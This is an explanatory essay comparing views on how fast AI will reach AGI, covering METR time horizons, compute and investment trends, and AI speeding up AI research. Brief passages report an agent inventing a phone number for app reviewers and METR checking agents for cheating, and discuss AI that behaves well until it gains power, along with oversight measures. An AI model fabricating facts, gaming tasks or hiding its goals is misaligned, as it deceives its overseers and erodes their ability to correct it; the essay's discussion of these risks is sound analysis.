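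Surveys of AI use can group very different activities together. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. This survey also counts a firm where one clerk drafts letters with AI the same as a firm that has reorganized all its work around AI.

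AI should spread fastest in software, because programmers like new tools and can test the results. Even there, more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished products. A METR study cited in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Agents' reliability has also improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

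In April 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 colleagues published a test in which they asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where its login details were and invented a phone number for the reviewers. A human had to step in for one of these errors. The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking the app's status. Although this was a single attempt at an easy app, the agent got through nearly all of the paperwork, which is the kind of barrier that the gradual view relies on.

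In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted the argument that AI would affect jobs slowly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his evidence, economic growth in the spring of 2026 was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This fits the gradual view, but it also fits a fast takeoff that hasn't started yet.

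### Work, control and harm

In the world that Narayanan and Kapoor project, AI does far more than it does today and people spend much of their time directing it. They compare this to manufacturing, where most workers once made things by hand and many now monitor machines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Specifying exactly what an AI should do would become a larger part of many jobs. Other work would remain because it is harder to automate. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs and talk to customers, and these tasks will take much longer to automate than motorway driving.

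They also expect automation to lower the price of whatever it produces, so people would move to tasks that AI can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. The tasks that count as "economically valuable" would keep changing, and so would the threshold for AGI, which is defined by those tasks, moving further away each time. This is a good reason to doubt that all jobs will vanish on one date, but it doesn't show that there would be enough supervising jobs for everyone who needs one, or that they would pay well.

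Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves, so they think people can keep control of it. Chess is an exception, since a human adds almost nothing to a chess computer. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions matter to their argument because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would be very hard to supervise.

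In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against having a person approve every decision an AI makes. They think the person would either approve decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security: audits before and during use, automatic shut-offs, access only to the data a task needs, and actions that people can reverse. They expect markets to reward this care and offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, the most cautious of four large developers, leads the field, while regulators revoked Cruise's licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They acknowledge social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and neither customers nor regulators forced companies to fix them.

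On this view, most of the harm comes from people using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about heavy job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They consider the risk of AI turning on humanity speculative, because a system that misread simple instructions would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with major ones. An AI that behaved well only until it had power would succeed in those minor roles. They treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and say researchers can look for it by examining a model's inner workings. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of a rival's military drives much of *AI 2027*.

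### Why they prefer resilience

Governments that expect one sudden, dangerous event have reason to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations they can watch. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. This could include screening orders for synthetic DNA or paying experts to find security flaws in hospital software. AI is hard to restrict because making it requires nothing as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would delay access by months at most. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also make each failure or theft more damaging and give those companies more power.

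Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan here, arguing that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. They concede in their reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse. For protection, they rely on defenders getting the same tools, as happened with earlier programs that search for software flaws automatically.

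This creates a tension in Kapoor and Narayanan's view, because the defenders include schools, hospitals and power grids, the kinds of organisation they expect to adopt AI slowly. A criminal could use a new model on the day of its release, while a small hospital might need a year to find the budget for a defence. They accept that such places are at real risk and that the US government's record on resilience has been poor. Their case against restrictions would be stronger if that record improved. Until then, restrictions could be worthwhile even if they brought only a few months' delay.

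### Could AGI remove the barriers itself?

The main weakness in the historical comparison is that AGI might be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors couldn't do. A firm doesn't reorganize for each new accountant, because the accountant reads the files, asks colleagues how things work and adapts. An AI that learned as well as a person could do the same. It could connect itself to old databases, write its own training guides and redesign the firm's procedures. New companies could start with AI staff and take customers from established firms that were slow to change.

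Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving itself. Several are legal. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, a better AI still can't sign it. A doctor who follows an AI's bad advice can face a malpractice claim, and an insurer will want a long record before covering a system that gives medical advice. Safety testing takes time, as it does for new drugs. Physical work needs machines that someone has to build, pay for and maintain.

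They add that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps that AI is good at, so the remaining delays are often in other steps. In a lawsuit, for example, AI can help both sides write more, but the case may not end any sooner.

This reply is strong where someone's permission is needed and weaker where the only obstacle is skill. An AI that learned quickly could overcome messy records and untrained staff within months. Licensing rules would remain, but governments can change them, especially if they fear that another country will move first. Medicine and aviation might therefore take decades to adopt AI, while advertising, customer support and much of software took a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect timescales to differ between sectors. A government that planned around the average pace could miss a collapse in one large occupation.

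Slow change can be profound. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that those who expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI might still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. That November, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

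Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By their definition, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI, strong AGI can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They think AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. None of them expects strong AGI before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agrees "only barely". At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

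The two camps also agree on many policies, which a government could adopt without deciding which camp is right. Both think AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want companies to report on their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and governments to hire staff who can follow what the industry is doing. They also think governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, because it would be dangerous.

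The agreement makes the two views hard to tell apart before it matters, since another few years of ordinary employment figures would fit both. One possible test is the arrival of a general-purpose personal assistant that works without special preparation. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that seeing one in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

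The two views differ most deeply on where strong AGI could come from. *AI 2027* argues that automated research inside AI companies could produce it, more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would slow its development to the pace of that use. They accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, the normal-technology view will have failed.

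## The view that AGI still needs new ideas

Today's AI barely learns from use. Companies train a model, freeze it and release it, so a customer's corrections don't change the released model. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that when conditions change, human experts have to gather new data and build a new model. People who hold the third view of AGI think this gap and several others will remain no matter how many chips companies buy.

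The present approach to AI is to train a large network on human-made data, fine-tune it and give it time to reason before it answers. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach won't produce human-level AGI by itself. They expect AGI to need some "evolutions", which add parts such as better memory to existing models, but they leave open whether it also needs a "paradigm shift", which would replace the models' design or the way they are trained. The dispute is therefore about whether the missing pieces are refinements that thousands of researchers are already working on or ideas that nobody has had yet.

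### Why growth alone might fall short

Bigger models need more data, but Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Companies increasingly train models on problems the models solve for themselves, although this works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AI could therefore become superb at proofs and remain mediocre at work that is harder to check, such as running a school.

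Real life also keeps producing cases that were not in the training data. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger dataset can't fix this, because there is always another rare case and the world keeps changing. For example, a dataset of every tax return ever filed would contain none filed under next year's rules.

A deeper worry is that AI may be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Today's models got such concepts from people, who had found them by observing and experimenting. Their prediction is an untested intuition. No single human could have made the leap either; it took a society centuries, and many AIs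 working together might manage it too.

If AI can't form new concepts, it may also be unable to invent the design needed to replace it. Sarma and colleagues call this an especially strong version of the argument, because the research feedback loop would never start.

### What five researchers say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says AI lacks a world model, meaning an internal picture good enough to predict what an action will do. Someone carrying a full cup through a door slows down because they foresee the spill. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build such models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Its method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable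 details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In Seoul in October, he said again that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

LeCun supports this with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, also about 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But a child staring at a wall takes in data at the same rate, and children born blind grow up just as intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters. The leading companies also no longer train on text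 alone.

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for helping found reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), says AI lacks goals and feedback from the world. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen, so it has no predictions about the world for events to correct. He wants systems that learn continually from their own actions, as a squirrel does, with no separate training phase.

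Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which stores facts and rules explicitly. In his newsletter in 2025, he complained that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. A conventional chess program never makes illegal moves, because it keeps an exact record of the board and checks each move against the rules.

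François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two students may get the same exam mark, one after a week's study and the other after memorising ten years of past papers, but only the first would cope well with a new subject. In his 2025 talk *How We Get to AGI*, he proposed combining the pattern recognition of neural networks with a search for short programs that explain a new problem. The search would build these programs from a growing library of reusable parts.

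Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving AI, gave Patel a longer and more practical list in October 2025. He said that AI agents couldn't remember what people told them, use a computer well or learn continually, and that fixing all this would take about a decade. He also criticised current reinforcement learning because, when a model reaches the right answer after several wrong turns, training rewards the wrong turns too.

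All five think something is missing, but their remedies conflict. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in, while Marcus wants to build in a good deal of structure. Karpathy thinks imitating human text is a useful start, but Sutton thinks it is the wrong place to begin. Their agreement is decent evidence that present AI is incomplete, but it does little to show that any particular invention will complete it.

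### Six proposed gaps

**Learning continually from experience.** A new paralegal learns how each partner likes contracts drafted and needs far fewer corrections after three months. An AI agent can save notes and reread them, but this works less well for skills, which take practice, than for facts. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system that learns by both watching and acting, with a controller that switches between the two. It combines them because watching alone doesn't separate cause from coincidence and acting alone takes a huge number of attempts. The design is a research plan, and they say methods for building it at scale don't exist yet.

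**Learning from few examples.** On 22 November 2026 LeCun complained that AI still can't drive a car anywhere a human could, although most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours and car companies have billions of hours of recordings. One reader replied that the teenager had already had 17 years of training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). The reply is fair, and a trained language model has a similar head start in language. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Learning quickly from text is therefore no longer a clear gap, though AI still learns physical skills more slowly than people do.

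**Lasting memory.** In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun complains that a language model works within a fixed window of text and retains nothing afterwards. The agent that forgot its login details while submitting an iPhone app had this problem. Developers have lengthened the window and added searchable stores of past work. These help, but the agent still has to save the right information and look for it at the right time. Of the gaps, this one seems most likely to close through ordinary engineering.

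**Models of the physical world.** A person can predict that a cat walking along a table will knock off a glass in its path. LeCun favours world models, which learn to make this kind of prediction. In 2025 Meta released one called V-JEPA 2, which it had trained on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories used it to pick up and move new objects, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. These results support his method, though moving a cup across a bench is much easier than clearing a kitchen.

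**Reliable long-range planning.** If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Karpathy says that at Tesla each extra nine of reliability took about as much work as the one before. LeCun used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue that the design of language models was doomed. But the calculation assumes the agent never notices its mistakes. Newer models often fix theirs, which helps explain how METR's time horizon on software tasks could reach 12 hours.

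**Dexterity.** A plumber has to work by touch behind a cistern, and the fittings differ in every house. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, though it worked slowly and made mistakes. LeCun said in November that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so the gap between machines and people is narrower in driving than in manual work.

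### Claims that newer models overtook

Sceptics have been wrong about specific limits many times. In 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The model continued the story by saying the drinker was now dead. Later models handle such stories easily. In early 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly.

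The ARC-AGI tests are the clearest case, because Chollet designed them to resist memorisation. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Although models grew enormously, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which seemed to prove Chollet's point. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power.

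Chollet's team published a harder version in March 2025, on which the best models scored in single digits. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored about 85%. The third version, released the following month, consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the best AI score at launch was 0.5%, while people could solve every game. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

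Chollet was right that making models bigger would not solve the first test, since models solved it only once they began to reason at length. Whether that counts as a breakthrough is debatable. It gave AI an ability that making models bigger had not, but it came from training existing models differently. The two results on the third test also pose problems for both camps. Better memory management outside the model closed most of the remaining gap, which suggests that small refinements can achieve what seemed to need a new idea. But OpenAI's engineers devised those methods, and Dupoux and colleagues would say this supports their complaint that humans still do part of the machine's learning.

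Karpathy's experience supports the case for refining existing methods. In October 2025 he said coding agents had been little use on his latest project because its code was unlike most code online. In January 2026 he wrote that the agents' share of his coding had risen from about 20% in November to 80% in December. Genewein and colleagues say that several supposedly basic flaws, including invented facts and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in a document, have also eased as developers extended existing methods. But they can't rule out that one of these flaws will prove impossible to remove that way.

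The sceptics reply that a test stops measuring general ability once companies know what is on it, because they can generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them. Success then shows only that a model can do puzzles of that kind. LeCun points instead to what AI still can't do. His November complaint about driving answered Elon Musk, who had declared that superintelligence was here after an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. If the proof holds up, it is an extraordinary achievement, but it wouldn't show that Claude could do very different work, such as running a building site.

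Both replies are sound, but sceptics can use them after every defeat, so they need a limit. Chollet gave one when he said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Such tasks are still plentiful in physical work and in jobs that require months of learning, but they are getting hard to find among short puzzles on a screen. Sarma and colleagues would watch how models that cost $10 billion or more to train do on problems unlike their training data, especially long problems that involve cause and effect. If those models still fail on such problems, the case that AGI needs a new idea will be much stronger.

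### If no breakthrough comes

Even without further breakthroughs, the world would change a great deal, because what AI can already do would become very cheap. Genewein and colleagues project this "cognitive industrialisation" from a fourfold yearly fall in computing costs. At that rate, a fixed task would cost today's price divided by 4^n after n years. The table compares their rate with two slower ones for a task that costs $1 billion today.

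| Yearly fall in computing cost | Cost after six years | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | about $244,000 | about $950 |
| 2-fold | about $16 million | about $980,000 |
| 1.5-fold (cheaper chips alone) | about $88 million | about $17 million |

Prices have recently fallen more than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite one study that found the price of reaching a given test score falling five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that found thirteenfold. Some of the drop came from sellers cutting their profits to compete, which can't continue once those profits are gone.

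They list work that AI has already done at great expense. It has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system behind most web servers, and drafted fixes for them. If such work cost a few dollars, a town council could replace the forty-year-old program that pays its pensions, and a volunteer project could check its code for flaws every night. Such work would become a commodity like electricity, and customers would switch freely between suppliers.

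Cheap computing would also make up for some unreliability. If an AI solves a problem on only 5% of its attempts, a hundred independent attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This helps only if checking is cheap too. If a legal opinion takes $1,000 of computing to produce and $1,000 of a lawyer's time to check, making the computing a thousand times cheaper would only about halve the total cost.

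AI would also keep improving. The refinements that make a fixed task cheaper also let companies build better models for the same money, so office work would keep changing. But robots would remain clumsy and agents would still have to be taught the same job again, so people would keep most manual work and the jobs that depend on years of knowing a particular place or client.

Several assumptions could fail. The most useful work may need the newest and largest models, which could cost more to run each year. Computer security is especially likely to need them, because last year's model is a poor defence against an attacker using this year's. Companies may also use much of their new computing power for research or simulations instead of serving customers. Progress in chips could slow too, since moving data between chips already limits how much of their power a large model can use.

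Genewein and colleagues argue that the fourfold rate doesn't require investment in chips to keep growing, because it counts only cheaper chips and better algorithms. But investors fund the research behind both, many of them because they expect AGI. If AI stopped gaining new abilities and these investors lost interest, costs might fall more slowly just when cheaper AI was the main benefit left.

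## How fast AI is improving, and what sets the pace

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, doubles every seven months by one calculation and every three by another. Both describe exponential growth, meaning the doubling time stays constant. For progress to accelerate in the way a fast takeoff requires, the doubling time would have to get shorter.

### How METR measures a time horizon

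METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes could therefore use this agent only for tasks much shorter than 12 hours.

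Performance also varies widely between tasks around this average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy B. Lee gives these horizons for leading models, using METR's newer estimate for GPT-5:

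| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is much less certain than the others. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest METR had. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR also has few very long tasks, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

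This uncertainty also affects the doubling time. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.5 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours.

METR's estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. METR (2026) retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Estimates for shorter periods depend more on the newest values, which are the least certain. Several later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, were about four months.

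### Objections to the chart

Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This matters more for the length of the horizon than for its growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

His other objection, that the tasks are unrealistic, is more serious. A computer scores them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Companies train their models heavily on work that a computer can score, so horizons on METR's tasks could grow faster than horizons on ordinary work. Naam thinks this has happened. In OpenAI's data on its own research, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data is weak evidence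 of a long-term trend because it covers only a few months at one company, but unlike METR's tasks, it comes from real work.

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for the same pattern in results from fields outside software, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

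William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1 may have come from crossing this easier range. But if Fithian is right, the growth since then is more impressive than it looks, because each tenfold increase has required a larger gain in ability.

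Kinniment and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems in November by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did and failed to design useful tests. The new tasks make the chart harder to saturate and also make it harder to reduce AI progress to one number.

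### Two years at three speeds

Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 16 hours today. If the horizon doubles every d months, after two years it will be 16 × 2^(24/d) hours. The table gives the results in working time, counting 2,000 hours as a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | As full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 4,700 hours | two years and four months |
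| 4 months | 6 | about 1,020 hours | six months |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 170 hours | one month |

The fastest rate gives a horizon 27 times as long as the slowest. The starting point matters nearly as much. If the horizon doubles every four months, a true horizon of 5.3 hours today would become about two months of work, while one of 66 hours would become about two years.

Finding out which rate was right would also take time, and a government that waited for the chart to show the answer could lose a year. After six months, the three horizons would be about 66, 45 and 29 hours, all within the error range METR gave for Opus 4.6.

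The middle rate roughly matches some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. More than 20 researchers described these extrapolations in a September 2026 warning, which Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. The agreement adds little confidence because such extrapolations tend to start from the same few measurements.

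Even an AI with a two-year time horizon wouldn't be AGI. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who start with no knowledge of the project. An engineer who has worked on the same program for years might finish a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes, and much of a senior employee's value lies in that kind of knowledge. METR also measures the horizon in only a few fields, on tasks with clear instructions. A hospital manager spends much of the day negotiating with people who want different things, and no program can grade the result.

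### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because models go from failing most of it to passing most of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, Epoch can still compare them through other models that took both. It assumes roughly that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

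where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

AI progress on Epoch's index sped up once and has continued at the faster rate. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch dates the speedup to around April 2024, close to when companies began training models to reason at length, and has measured a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

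The scale has no natural zero, so Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5, and nobody knows how many points separate it from AGI. The index can show only whether models are improving faster than before on the kinds of test it includes. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability but warned that these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a coding test on which models can't use outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule acceleration out.

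### Chips, money, algorithms and people

In Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute, spending accounts for 38% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, algorithms for 45% and chips for 17%. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow tenfold in about 18 months instead of 11. Genewein and colleagues also cite estimates that algorithms are improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the yearly growth factor of effective compute.

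Spending is the input most likely to slow down. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That growth is already slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth behind the earlier estimate. If their spending grew 2.5-fold a year after 2026, it would pass $11 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of world output. Investors might fund another year or two of such growth but could hardly fund five.

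Electricity also limits the pace. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If this continued while chips did 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, a one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest today, would have to be replaced by one of about 23 gigawatts within three years. That is roughly three-quarters of Britain's average electricity demand. Companies can spread training across several sites or run it for longer, but power stations and transmission lines usually take years to build.

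AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. These companies can't build new factories quickly, so a memory shortage could hold back even AI companies with plenty of money and electricity. The expected shortage of high-quality text would probably slow AI's progress in programming and mathematics less than in work that computers can't check.

Research labour has also grown quickly. The figures Ho and Whitfill used imply that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. No company can recruit experts at that rate for long. AI could become the main source of growth in research labour, which is why it matters so much whether AI already speeds up research.

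### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The companies' own indices mostly measure how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If AI wrote every experiment and people spent the time they saved on checking its work, AI's share would rise but the pace would stay the same.

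Anthropic's public report in August also estimated the effect on pace, acknowledging a significant speed-up but putting it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

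The difference between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether a company reports crossing a threshold, even though it is meaningless as a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

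METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

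Estimates of the speed-up also depend on whether unreleased models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and its rate otherwise didn't change. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This may partly explain why Epoch finds steady progress where METR finds acceleration. A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, without the best score in the industry rising any faster.

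METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it, Infobae reported. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be going twice as fast as before with AI's help and about 1.2 times as fast without it, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

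Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole could be speeding up by much less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go only about twice as fast.

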